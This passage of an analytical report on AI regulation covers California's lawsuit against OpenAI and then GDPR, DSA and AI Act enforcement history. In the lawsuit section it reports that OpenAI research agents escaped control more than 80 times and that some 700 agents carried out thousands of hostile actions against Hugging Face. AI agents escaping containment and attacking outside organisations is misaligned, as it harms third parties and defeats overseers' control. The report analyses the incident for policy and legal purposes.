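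These points explain why Bonta used the older laws, but he could have added an SB 53 claim to them. He may have left it out because a weak claim could hurt later cases. If a judge accepted OpenAI's reading of an ambiguous framework in the first case under the statute, other developers would cite the ruling. He may also not yet have had the internal documents to prove what the framework required and what staff did. If so, he could ask to add an SB 53 claim once OpenAI has handed over its records.

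His choice of older law is also less telling because he had already said that such laws apply to AI. In September 2025, discussing ChatGPT's effect on children, he told a San Francisco Standard reporter that existing antitrust, consumer protection and criminal laws all applied to AI (*California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*, 2025). He also issued two legal advisories that year reminding companies to comply with existing law. The October 2026 press release about the subpoena named two newer state chatbot laws that he was ready to enforce once they took effect, but it did not mention SB 53, which had been in force for nine months.

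### What the state could win

The state has asked for civil penalties, court orders and the money that OpenAI gained through the alleged misconduct. IBTimes UK reports that the requested penalty is $2,500 for each violation and each defendant. The complaint names two defendants, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC. It also allows the state to name up to 100 more later.

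The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. The table shows the combined maximum for the two named defendants under several ways of counting. The figure of 17,000 hostile actions comes from Hugging Face's interim report, which the Iowa Attorney General cited in the August letter to OpenAI. The last row is only an illustration.

| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
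|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that took part in the attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each hostile action against Hugging Face | 17,000 | $85 million |
| Each misleading message to the public | 100,000 | $500 million |

A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $400,000 in about ten minutes. But UCL penalties can be very large when each misleading message counts as a violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson*, a case about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties in 2022. The trial judge had set $1,250 for each violation and counted hundreds of thousands of marketing communications. The appeals court struck another $42 million or so for conversations with doctors, because the state had not shown what the company's staff said in them.

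That case only partly helps California. Johnson & Johnson sent its materials to doctors and patients who were deciding whether to use a medical device. OpenAI made many of its statements about testing in reports and blog posts that most ChatGPT users have never opened. California could argue that each reader or each customer counts as a separate violation, but a judge might count each publication once. Penalties for a few hundred publications would total less than $5 million.

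The request for OpenAI's profits is also hard to value. Internal tests don't directly earn money, so the state would have to connect unsafe testing to money OpenAI later made from a released model. The state might argue that the company saved money and time by testing carelessly, and should give up the value of those savings.

A court order could cost much more than any of these. If an order delayed a model by four weeks, and that model would have raised the same company's sales by 10%, the company would lose about $150 million in revenue. But an order to isolate its tests and monitor its agents would cost OpenAI little, since it announced both measures in August. Such an order would still benefit the state, because OpenAI would risk punishment for disobeying a judge if it later dropped those measures.

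### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had worked extensively and openly to address the problem and would keep working with Bonta's office. Besides the August reports and the tighter safeguards, OpenAI had notified affected organisations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). In September it had also published a framework for disclosing such incidents, promising to lean towards openness when it was unsure how much an incident mattered.

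He is right that the problem is wider than OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that Meta, Anthropic and British government researchers had made similar disclosures. But a company usually cannot defend itself by showing that others did the same thing, and the deception claim is also about OpenAI's own assurances.

The reply is stronger as an argument about incentives. OpenAI counted more than 80 losses of control and gave the number to Bonta, who included it in his press statement. A company that kept worse records, or never looked, would have had fewer to disclose. The state could answer that it is suing partly because OpenAI would not explain the number, but a competitor's lawyer might still advise against counting such incidents too carefully.

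Bonta's response to Anthropic's incidents should make it clearer whether he is treating OpenAI differently. He said in September that his office was examining both companies, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. If he takes no action against Anthropic, other developers may conclude that OpenAI was sued for being in the headlines. But there could also be good reasons for the difference, such as Anthropic having had fewer incidents or given fuller answers.

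### The 2025 agreement on OpenAI's restructuring

Bonta had dealt with OpenAI's safety practices before SB 53 took effect. In 2025 OpenAI needed to satisfy him and the Attorney General of Delaware, where it is incorporated, before it could reorganise its for-profit business. The San Francisco Standard noted that the two could complicate or stop the plan. They used that power to press the company on ChatGPT's safety, although Bonta said he would leave "the how" to OpenAI.

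He cleared the restructuring later that year after OpenAI signed a binding agreement with security commitments. According to Shopifreaks, one commitment was to have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model. After the attack, he might also have been able to argue that OpenAI had broken the agreement if the committee never reviewed the research model, or reviewed it without looking at the test environment. OpenAI could reply that the commitment applied only to models it releases.

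The lawsuit's two claims do not rest on the agreement. Enforcing it would have drawn attention to whether Bonta had negotiated strong enough terms, which critics were already questioning. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes a letter in May in which a group of more than 50 labour, charity and civic organisations asked him to revisit the deal, get an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets, and check whether the OpenAI Foundation was keeping its commitments. They were mostly concerned with charitable money and the board's independence, which have little to do with escaped agents.

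The agreement may still be useful as evidence. If OpenAI assured the state in 2025 that a committee would review every model, and then ran a dangerous one without a proper review, that would support the accusation that its safety promises were misleading. But other companies would have learned almost nothing from a case based on the agreement itself, because none of them signed it. Bonta also had more influence over OpenAI before he approved the restructuring.

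### What other states have done

Other states can bring similar cases without a law like SB 53. The fifteen attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August, led by Iowa's, said it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes. They told the company to preserve eleven categories of evidence and warned that a court could punish it for failing to do so. They also demanded that OpenAI not retaliate against staff who reported unlawful or harmful activity.

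Several attorneys general have said they are investigating breaches tied to OpenAI's models, according to Reuters. Eight states sued the company in October, but over harm ChatGPT allegedly does to its users. In September, Bonta joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general who asked Congress to regulate large AI developers.

### How much the lawsuit should change expectations

Bonta acted quickly for such a difficult case, suing ten days after the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic its first specific questions about the incidents. He did so even though the state has financial reasons to leave OpenAI alone. According to the Los Angeles Times, AI attracted $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

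A less flattering explanation is that Bonta, an elected official, can gain politically from suing a company that many voters distrust. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* quotes his newsletter from the following Sunday, in which he said OpenAI had put "growth and speed ahead of safety". He gets the publicity whether or not he wins. But his staff now face what could be years of work against well-paid lawyers, which a regulator with purely political motives might have avoided by sending another letter.

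The case shows that California may sue companies when their public descriptions of testing are wrong, or when their models escape and attack others. It provides almost no guidance on what happens if companies file a report late, publish a poor framework or ignore the one they have. The remedy is also unknown, and no court has ruled on any of the allegations.

One reading is that California responded quickly and forcefully to a serious lapse, and that companies should care little which statute it used, because the threat comes from the office that can enforce SB 53 and several other laws. The other is that the state's dedicated AI safety law apparently played no part in the case, which was the clearest opportunity to use it in its first year. On that reading, a company that never loses control of a model in public could treat SB 53's duties as paperwork.

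The two readings concern different questions and are better estimated separately. After the silence over GPT-5.3-Codex, the probability that Bonta is an active regulator was about 0.47. If an active regulator would sue over an attack like this within four months with probability 0.3, and a passive one with probability 0.05, the lawsuit raises that figure to about 0.84. This is an estimate of his willingness to sue, and a settlement for a small sum would lower it again.

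Suppose companies initially thought the Attorney General was equally likely to be willing or unwilling to use SB 53. Suppose also that he would have included it in this case with probability 0.5 if willing and 0.1 if unwilling. Its absence then lowers the probability that he is willing from 0.5 to about 0.36. The drop is moderate because he had good reasons to leave the law out, and he may still add it. Competitors should therefore worry more about enforcement by California than they did in July, although the risk of enforcement under SB 53 itself now looks slightly lower.

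Companies could respond by saying less about how they test their models, since a firm that makes no assurances is hard to accuse of misleading anyone. SB 53 limits that response by requiring large developers to publish frameworks and risk summaries. The state can compare these documents with what the company did, and a misleading statement could support another case under the UCL even if Bonta never brings a claim under SB 53.

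## What GDPR's first years show

Neither the Commission nor California has yet made a company pay a penalty for a lapse involving its AI models, so companies have to judge both partly by how similar regulators have behaved. The closest precedent for Brussels is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which has applied since 25 May 2018. It lets authorities fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities have since announced billions of euros in fines. But in Ireland, which supervises many of the largest technology companies, those companies have paid less than 0.5 percent of the total.

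### One lead authority for each company

GDPR leaves enforcement to national data protection authorities. Under an arrangement known as the one-stop shop, a company that handles personal data across the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main European establishment. Google, Meta and TikTok run their European business from Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads most of the biggest cases, while Amazon has its European base in Luxembourg.

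The lead authority investigates, writes a draft decision and sends it to the other authorities concerned, which can object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute. The lead authority then issues the final decision under its own national procedures. This system spares companies a separate investigation in every country, but it also lets them choose their main regulator by deciding where to put their headquarters.

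Under GDPR, an authority could act quickly when it did not have to wait for another. In January 2019, less than eight months after GDPR took effect, France's data protection authority fined Google €50 million for failing to explain clearly how it used people's data and to get valid consent for personalised advertising. The French authority could act alone because it found that Google's Dublin office did not yet have the power to decide how the company used the data. Google transferred that responsibility to Dublin the same month, which made the Irish authority its lead regulator.

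Ireland was much slower. According to the Data Protection Commission's list of fines, its first was €75,000 in April 2020 against Tusla, a state agency for children and families. It first fined a large technology company that December, when it ordered Twitter to pay €450,000 for reporting a data breach late and documenting it poorly. A decision on such narrow grounds is easy to defend in court, and Twitter paid. But the fine was less than 0.02 percent of Twitter's annual turnover and came about two years after the inquiry began, so it gave other companies little reason to report their own breaches faster.

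### The largest fines and what became of them

The table lists some of the best-known GDPR fines.

| Decision | Authority and company | Fine | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | France, Google | €50 million | France's highest administrative court upheld it in 2020 |
| December 2020 | Ireland, Twitter | €450,000 | Twitter paid |
| July 2021 | Luxembourg, Amazon | €746 million | A court annulled it in March 2026 |
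| August 2021 | Ireland, WhatsApp | €225 million | Still under appeal in April 2026 |
| May 2023 | Ireland, Meta | €1.2 billion | Still under appeal in April 2026 |
| November 2024 | Italy, OpenAI | €15 million | A court annulled it in March 2026 |
| April 2025 | Ireland, TikTok | €530 million | A court upheld the finding of a breach in June 2026 |
| August 2026 | Netherlands, Uber | €825 million | Uber said it would appeal |
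| September 2026 | Ireland, Google | €403 million | Not payable until a court confirms it |

The law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) counted €7.1 billion in fines across Europe by January 2026, including about €1.2 billion in the latest year. Nine of the ten largest were against big technology companies, and Ireland had imposed eight of the ten. Courts later overturned some of the fines included in the total. Amazon's, which made up about a tenth of the total, was overturned two months after the survey came out.

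Authorities have not slowed down since. In August and September 2026, they fined Uber and Google a combined €1.2 billion more. *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Uber's fine, the second-largest ever under GDPR, was for letting software suspend drivers' accounts without properly informing them. In November, Ireland fined the operator of the dating app Tinder €11 million over users' requests for their own data (European Data Protection Board, *Irish Data Protection Commission fines MTCH EUR 11 million*).

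### Why the Irish cases took years

Most entries on the Irish list have an inquiry number that appears to give the year and month the inquiry began. Ten of the fines on large technology companies have one, and for these the time from inquiry to decision ranged from 19 months to just over six years, with a median of about three years.

Google's latest fine took longer than any of them. The Data Protection Commission (2026) opened its inquiry into Google's use of location data in February 2020 and announced the fine in September 2026, for conduct between May 2018 and February 2020. A Google spokesman replied that the case was about old rules and that the company had substantially changed its practices from 2019 on, according to Journal du Net's *La Commission irlandaise pour la protection des données inflige à Google*. If it did, much of the commission's order to comply within six months may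 be redundant.

The delay also made the fine cheaper for Google. At the 12 percent discount rate used earlier, a €403 million fine paid six years and seven months after an inquiry opened would have cost the equivalent of about €190 million on the opening day. If appeals delay payment by another five years, the figure falls to about €108 million, ignoring any interest Google might owe.

The one-stop shop explains only part of the delay that critics often blame on it. In the WhatsApp case, Ireland opened its inquiry in December 2018 and sent its draft decision to the other authorities in December 2020. Their objections and the Board's ruling took another eight months, so about three-quarters of the time had passed before any other authority could object.

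Authorities have also had too few staff for their caseloads. In 2025 the Irish regulator received 16,160 new cases, 45 percent more than the year before, and finished 11,734, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). Most were presumably small complaints, but the regulator must handle them while it investigates Google. In September 2018 the researcher Johnny Ryan complained about Google's system for auctioning advertising space. Echo Live's *Court dismisses academic's challenge against DPC over investigation into Google complaint* reports that the Court of Appeal accepted that the regulator must set priorities and let it put his complaint aside while it ran its own inquiry. An Irish commissioner expected even the preliminary conclusions of that inquiry only in early 2026, more than seven years after the complaint, according to Newman's *Irish Google adtech probe draft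 conclusion due in early 2026, official says* (2025).

National procedures differ too. An Irish fine is not payable until a court confirms it, even if the company does not appeal. DLA Piper notes that Luxembourg's law binds its authority to professional secrecy, so it cannot publish details of individual cases. Authorities also had different rules on when a company could see the evidence against it and what role a complainant could play, so they sometimes argued about procedure before reaching the substance of a case.

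### How other authorities raised the WhatsApp fine

The one-stop shop slowed the WhatsApp case but made the fine much larger. Ireland's regulator had found that WhatsApp did not tell people clearly enough what it did with their data, including what it shared with other Facebook companies. In its draft decision, the regulator proposed a fine of between €30 million and €50 million.

Several other authorities objected, and the dispute went to the Board. In July 2021 the Board told Ireland to add a finding that GDPR's general principle of transparency had been breached, and to raise the fine. In setting the new amount, Ireland had to count the turnover of the whole Facebook group and take account of all the breaches together instead of only the most serious one. The final fine was €225 million, at least four and a half times what Ireland had proposed.

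The Board went further in Meta's case two years later. Ireland's draft had ordered Meta to stop sending European users' data to the United States but had not included a fine. The Board told Ireland to impose one, as The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026) recounts, and Ireland fined Meta the record €1.2 billion, about 1 percent of its annual turnover. The order gave Meta five months to stop the transfers, but within two months the EU approved a new legal arrangement for them, so Meta never had to stop.

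The largest Irish fines are therefore weaker evidence of the Irish regulator's resolve than their size suggests. Its draft decisions were a better guide to what it would do by itself. But companies also had to pay attention to the Board, because a lenient lead authority could no longer guarantee a lenient outcome.

### How little Ireland has collected

The amounts below come from adding up the Irish regulator's own list, grouped by the year of each decision.

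| Year of decision | Fines imposed | Collected by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €0.8 million | €0.8 million |
| 2021 | €225.3 million | €0.3 million |
| 2022 | €1,077.6 million | €17.6 million |
| 2023 | €1,551.8 million | €1.3 million |
| 2024 | €652.1 million | €0.04 million |
| 2025 | €530.8 million | €0.1 million |

Companies and other organisations have paid about €20 million of the €4.04 billion in GDPR fines that Ireland has imposed. Most of that came from a single Facebook fine of €17 million. Large technology companies have paid 0.4 percent of their fines, while banks, councils, charities and other smaller organisations have paid about four-fifths of their €3.3 million. After the Google decision, The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) put the total imposed at about €4.5 billion, of which companies had still paid barely €20 million.

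The regulator could not have collected the money sooner. A company has 28 days to appeal, and the law forbids collection until the appeal is over. In January 2026 many of the appeals were also waiting for the EU's Court of Justice to rule in a case brought by WhatsApp, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). A few judgments could lead to payment of a large part of the uncollected fines. Until then, a company fined in Ireland can delay payment for years by appealing, and almost any company fined hundreds of millions of euros will do so.

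The first big judgment came in June 2026, when Ireland's High Court upheld the regulator's finding that TikTok had broken the rules on sending data to China. But the court told the regulator to reconsider its order suspending the transfers, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026). Reports conflict on the €530 million fine. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* that the court had upheld it, while The Irish Times reported that the ruling on the fine was still to come.

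### Fines that shrank or fell in court

Some early GDPR fines were much smaller than regulators had first proposed. In July 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection authority, announced plans to fine British Airways £183 million and the hotel group Marriott £99 million for failing to protect customers' data. In October 2020 it fined British Airways £20 million and Marriott £18.4 million, which were 89 and 81 percent less than the proposed amounts.

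The pandemic had badly hurt both companies, but the authority attributed only £4 million of each reduction to it. Most of the rest of the reductions came after the companies contested its evidence and its calculation of the fines. Decision Marketing's *ICO inaction exposed again as EU GDPR fines top €7bn* puts the UK's total GDPR fines since 2018 at £65 million, and these two fines still make up more than half of that.

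Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, began investigating Amazon's targeted advertising in 2019 and fined the company in July 2021, Paperjam reports. A court upheld the fine in March 2025, but a higher court annulled it a year later because of flaws in the CNPD's reasoning. The judges said the CNPD had not examined whether Amazon acted intentionally or negligently, had not considered other sanctions, and had imposed the fine almost automatically, according to CNA's *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine*.

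The CNPD fined Amazon before the EU's Court of Justice made clear that a fine requires proof of intent or negligence. CNPD (2026) stressed that the court had confirmed almost all of its findings against Amazon. In August the CNPD was preparing a new decision with the other EU authorities, according to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof* (2026). Amazon may still have to pay a fine, but it would come more than seven years after the investigation opened.

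Italy's fine on OpenAI failed for a different reason. The Italian authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 after a fault showed some users the titles of other users' conversations. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for several GDPR breaches and ordered it to run a public information campaign. A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) described enforcement against generative AI as "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors".

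The Rome judgment was almost entirely about the one-stop shop, according to PPC Land. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT or when the fault occurred, so any national authority could investigate it then. By the time Italy fined it, OpenAI had made an Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data. The court held that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI and did not decide whether the company had broken the law, according to a PPC Land analysis of the published reasoning. A company could apparently escape a case by setting up in another member state before the authority had finished.

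### What websites did when the law took effect

Uncollected fines would matter less if companies had obeyed the law anyway. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) is the best-known measurement of how they reacted. It examines the outside technology vendors that supply websites with advertising, audience measurement and similar tools. Many of these vendors collect data about a site's visitors. Under GDPR, a site that uses them takes on legal risk because it needs a valid reason to share the data.

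*Privacy and Market Concentration* tracked which vendors the same 27,000-plus leading websites used over time. In the week after GDPR took effect, the sites' use of vendors for visitors in the EU fell by 15 percent. Sites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so Google and Facebook gained a larger share of what remained. But the overall fall in vendor use had disappeared by the end of 2018.

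Websites therefore cut back and returned to their old level before France issued the first large fine, against Google in January 2019. One interpretation is that they feared strict enforcement and relaxed when it didn't come.

Two findings support this. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's *Privacy & market concentration* (2020), an earlier version of the study, reported that websites facing larger potential penalties dropped more vendors. The effect also lasted among advertising vendors, the category regulators examined most closely. If websites had been responding only to the law's text, regulators' attention should have made little difference.

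But websites' use of vendors could also have recovered for reasons unrelated to enforcement. Many websites may have switched off a vendor in May because they had not yet signed the right contract or installed a consent tool, then legally switched it back on in the autumn. Websites were also adding more outside tools over time, so use might have returned to its old level while staying below what it would have been without GDPR. Even in advertising, the effect may have lasted because vendors there rely heavily on personal data and so found it hardest to comply.

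The speed of the recovery is another reason for doubt. Seven months without a fine is weak evidence that a regulator is passive, because cases against large companies usually take longer than that. Website owners who understood this would not have fully reversed a 15 percent cut by December. Either website owners read far too much into a few months without a fine, or most of the recovery had another cause.

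A second study suggests that enforcement itself had some effect later. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior* (2024) measured visits to 6,387 websites in 13 countries, from 11 months before GDPR took effect to 19 months after. It used the traffic of sites and users outside GDPR's reach to estimate how much traffic each site would have had without the law. It found that smaller sites and those people visit for pleasure lost the most, and that their losses kept growing during the first wave of enforcement. This could mean that sites added more intrusive consent notices once authorities began to act. But the study didn't measure compliance, and people may have stayed away for other reasons.

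### Breach reports and orders

Companies promptly obeyed GDPR's rule on reporting data breaches, which requires organisations to tell their regulator about most breaches within 72 hours. Reports in the UK quadrupled within months, according to a source cited in *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025). By 2025, European authorities were receiving an average of 443 reports a day, 22 percent more than a year earlier, according to DLA Piper. The Commission has proposed limiting the rule to serious breaches, partly because authorities receive more reports than they can use.

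Some of the increase occurred because many organisations had no duty to report before 2018 and because cyberattacks have become more common. Nobody knows how many breaches companies still hide. But the threat of fines clearly did not stop companies from reporting, which is what supporters of a gentle start under the AI Act warn it could do. A data breach may be easier to admit than a loss of control over an AI agent, because companies report thousands of breaches every month and one more attracts little attention.

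Orders also seem to have changed conduct more reliably than fines. Amazon had complied with the CNPD's order on advertising before the final hearing, even though it never had to pay the fine. In Italy, OpenAI restored ChatGPT about a month after the emergency block, once it had added clearer information for users, a way to object to the use of their data and an age check. The authority did not fine OpenAI until 19 months later, and the fine was overturned.

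An order to stop a service or a profitable practice costs a company money every day, and the company cannot always delay complying until its appeal ends, as it can with a fine. The paper mills in the American pollution study showed the opposite pattern, responding to fines but not to formal steps that carried no fine. However, few of those steps probably threatened to close a mill. The GDPR cases suggest that the cost of an order matters more than whether it comes with a fine.

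### Whether the slow start did lasting damage

There is some evidence that companies still treat GDPR as a minor expense, as they probably would if weak early enforcement had ruined its credibility. *The European Union general data protection regulation* predicted "an extended tussle" between authorities and companies such as Google and Facebook, which would use bargaining and delay to weaken the law. The Irish appeals fit that description. Companies also kept whatever they earned from practices that took regulators years to examine, and no later fine can restore the privacy that people lost in the meantime.

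Twitter paid its €450,000 fine and Facebook paid its €17 million fine, but WhatsApp and Meta appealed against every larger fine they received from Ireland. A fine of €400 million is worth spending a few million euros on lawyers to challenge, however much a company respects the regulator, so the long appeals do not show that companies hold it in contempt. They might appeal just as often against a regulator that had been strict from the start.

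The size of later fines is stronger evidence against lasting damage. Ireland fined nobody in GDPR's first 22 months, but between 2021 and 2025 it imposed an average of more than €800 million a year. No large company could now assume that Ireland will not fine it. The Netherlands has also imposed a very large fine on a big technology company, Uber.

EU legislators have also tried to fix the procedure. Under a regulation they adopted in late 2025, a lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision in a cross-border case, with up to 12 more for the most complex ones. The regulation also standardises the rights of companies and complainants, and it starts to apply in April 2027. Its deadlines would have shortened many of the Irish inquiries considerably, but they don't speed up the courts. An authority with too few staff might meet the deadline by investigating less thoroughly,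 and then lose more often on appeal.

The evidence suggests that authorities can recover from a slow start, but that it takes them a long time. Ireland took more than three years to issue a fine that a large company would notice, and eight years after GDPR took effect it still hasn't collected most of the money from its fines. Companies seem to have become more convinced that violations will lead to fines than that they will have to pay those fines soon. An equally slow recovery in AI enforcement would come too late to affect several generations of products from a developer whose models are out of date within a year.

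### What carries over to the AI Office

The AI Office is the sole enforcer of the AI Act's rules for model providers, so it avoids GDPR's jurisdictional problems. A provider cannot escape a case by moving its headquarters, as OpenAI did in Italy. The Office also follows a single procedure and does not have to negotiate its draft decisions with authorities in 26 other countries. EU legislators had already moved toward central enforcement with the Digital Services Act, which puts the largest online platforms under the Commission. A single enforcer would have cut up to eight of the 32 months from the WhatsApp case, but it would not have shortened Ireland's two-year investigation.

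Collection should be easier as well. An appeal to the EU's courts does not normally suspend a Commission fine, so the company has to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee while it waits. Intel paid its fine provisionally, which is why the Commission later owed it interest. A provider fined under the AI Act would therefore bear most of the cost soon after the decision, even if its appeal took years. The long delay before Irish fines become payable comes mainly from Irish law.

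Long appeals also happen when a central regulator enforces the law. In July 2026 the EU's highest court upheld the Commission's 2018 decision against Google over its Android operating system and a fine of €4.1 billion, according to Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine*. Other companies had to wait eight years to learn that the fine would stand. A shortage of staff would also slow a central regulator, and one case against a company such as Google could occupy much of a small team.

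The disadvantage of a single enforcer is that if the AI Office is timid, no other European authority can overrule it or bring the case itself. Under the GDPR, other authorities multiplied Ireland's fine on WhatsApp and made Ireland fine Meta, and France acted against Google before Ireland was ready. The United States is closer to the GDPR arrangement, because attorneys general in other states can sue OpenAI whatever California does.

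The AI Office can learn most directly from Luxembourg's mistake. Fines under the AI Act also depend on intent or negligence, which the CNPD did not examine in 2021, and the Commission has no excuse for repeating that omission. To avoid the same outcome for its first fine, the Commission would have to show what the provider's staff knew and when, and why a milder measure would not have been enough.

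## How long other new regulators took to impose a first sanction

France issued its first GDPR fine against a large technology company eight months after the law took effect, while Ireland took 31 months. Comparing more laws helps to show which is closer to normal, but the result depends heavily on the choice of laws. People remember laws that produced famous fines more readily than laws that nobody enforced.

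The laws in the table below each gave an authority new powers over large companies from a known date. They were chosen because their enforcer or procedure resembles that of the AI Act or SB 53, regardless of how quickly the first fine came or how large it was. The Commission enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how the largest platforms can use their market power. California's Attorney General enforces the state's Consumer Privacy Act. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, are less similar and are included for contrast.

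| Law or authority | Powers began | First formal request | First proceedings | First fine on a major company | Months from powers to fine | Share of legal maximum | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA (Commission) | August 2023 | October 2023 | December 2023 | X, €120 million, December 2025 | 27 | Unclear | No ruling yet |
| DMA (Commission) | March 2024 | None announced | March 2024 | Apple, €500 million, and Meta, €200 million, April 2025 | 14 | About 1% each | Both appealed |
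| California Consumer Privacy Act (Attorney General) | July 2020 | Private notices | None announced | Sephora, $1.2 million, August 2022 | 26 | No fixed maximum | Settled |
| GDPR (national authorities) | May 2018 | None announced | 2018 | Google in France, €50 million, January 2019 | 8 (31 in Ireland) | About 1% | Upheld |
| CFPB | July 2011 | Examination of the bank | None announced | Capital One, $25 million, July 2012 | 12 | No fixed maximum | Settled |
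| UK Online Safety Act (Ofcom) | March 2025 | April 2025 | June 2025 | None among its first five fines; it fined 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 | 7 (4chan) | 0.1% | 4chan sued Ofcom in the US |

The count of months starts when the authority could first punish a breach. The percentages are approximate, and most show the fine as a share of a limit based on the turnover of the company's whole group.

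By early December 2026, the Commission had been able to fine model providers for four months, and California had been able to enforce SB 53 for eleven. Neither was late yet compared with the other regulators in the table, of which only Ofcom and the French data protection authority had fined anyone within eleven months.

### The Commission's case against X

The DSA is the closest precedent for the AI Act. Under it, the Commission supervises platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024). That is twice the AI Act's limit for model providers. A case usually moves from requests for information to formal proceedings, then to preliminary findings and a decision.

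The social network X had to meet all its duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA) from late August 2023, according to EU Reporter's *Commission sends request for information to X under the Digital Services Act* (2023). On 12 October the Commission asked X about terrorist content, violence and hate speech that had spread after Hamas attacked Israel. It opened formal proceedings against X on 18 December, according to its record of DSA cases.

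The AI Office sent its first requests 22 days after its powers began, compared with about seven weeks under the DSA, but it was slower after that. Under the DSA, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X 67 days after its first request. By 3 December 2026, 101 days after the first requests to AI developers, the Commission had announced no proceedings against any of them. But officials could read the posts on X themselves, whereas they depend on OpenAI and Anthropic for most of what they know about the escaped agents.

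The Commission started its case against X quickly but took 26 months from its first request to reach a decision. It published preliminary findings in July 2024 and was still demanding documents and technical access in January 2025. It fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, nearly two years after opening proceedings.

The European Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) describes the three breaches that led to the fine. X sold a blue "verified" checkmark to anyone who paid, without meaningfully checking who they were. Its public archive of advertisements left out information such as who had paid for them. X also obstructed researchers seeking access to public data. Outsiders could observe much of this without seeing X's internal records.

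None of these breaches was the reason for the first request. The Commission had opened the case partly over illegal content and manipulation of information, and in December 2025 it said it was still investigating both. Its November 2026 record lists no finding on either, almost three years after the proceedings began.

The severity of the €120 million fine is unclear. X does not publish full accounts, but outside estimates put its annual revenue at roughly $2.5 billion to $3 billion. The fine was most of the legal maximum if only that revenue counts, but a small part of it if the Commission could also count the revenue of other companies controlled by X's owner, Elon Musk. Chan (2025) reported in *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* that the decision also risked renewing tension with Washington over free speech.

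X then had 60 working days to tell the Commission how it would fix the checkmark, and 90 to submit a plan for the other two breaches. The Commission accepted an action plan in July 2026, about 33 months after its first request, even though the faults were fairly visible.

### Fines for poor risk assessments

The Commission's next DSA fine is more relevant to AI developers. In May 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to assess properly how often illegal products reached its customers. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, and the AI Act has a similar requirement for providers of the most capable models.

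The European Commission judged Temu's risk assessment inadequate. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu relied on general information about online shopping, seriously underestimated the danger on its own site, and did not properly examine how its recommendations and its deals with influencers could spread illegal products.

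The Commission used product tests as well as Temu's answers to prove this. An independent testing organisation bought products on Temu for the Commission, and a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had parts that could suffocate a child. Customs and market surveillance authorities supplied more evidence.

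The Commission punished Temu for a poor risk assessment 19 months after opening proceedings, which suggests that a new regulator doesn't have to start with missed deadlines and missing documents. A case against an AI developer would be harder, because a regulator can't measure the risk of future accidents by buying and testing a sample of products, as was possible with Temu's chargers. The nearest equivalent would be a formal evaluation in which outside experts show that a model can do something its developer had called unlikely.

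In July 2026 the Commission fined another marketplace, AliExpress, €550 million. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the company had failed both to assess the risk of illegal products and to take effective measures against it. In November the Commission made a similar accusation against Temu in preliminary findings. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that, in the Commission's view, Temu required test reports for very few products and punished individual shops rather than the traders behind them. Temu had already been fined for underestimating these risks and could now face a second fine for failing to reduce them.

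No court has yet upheld either fine. Temu called its fine disproportionate and was considering an appeal, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*. *AliExpress hit with record EU fine* (Oelofse, 2026) reported that AliExpress planned to appeal. If the EU's judges decide that the Commission set too high a standard for risk assessments, AI developers will also rely on that decision.

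### Commitments instead of fines

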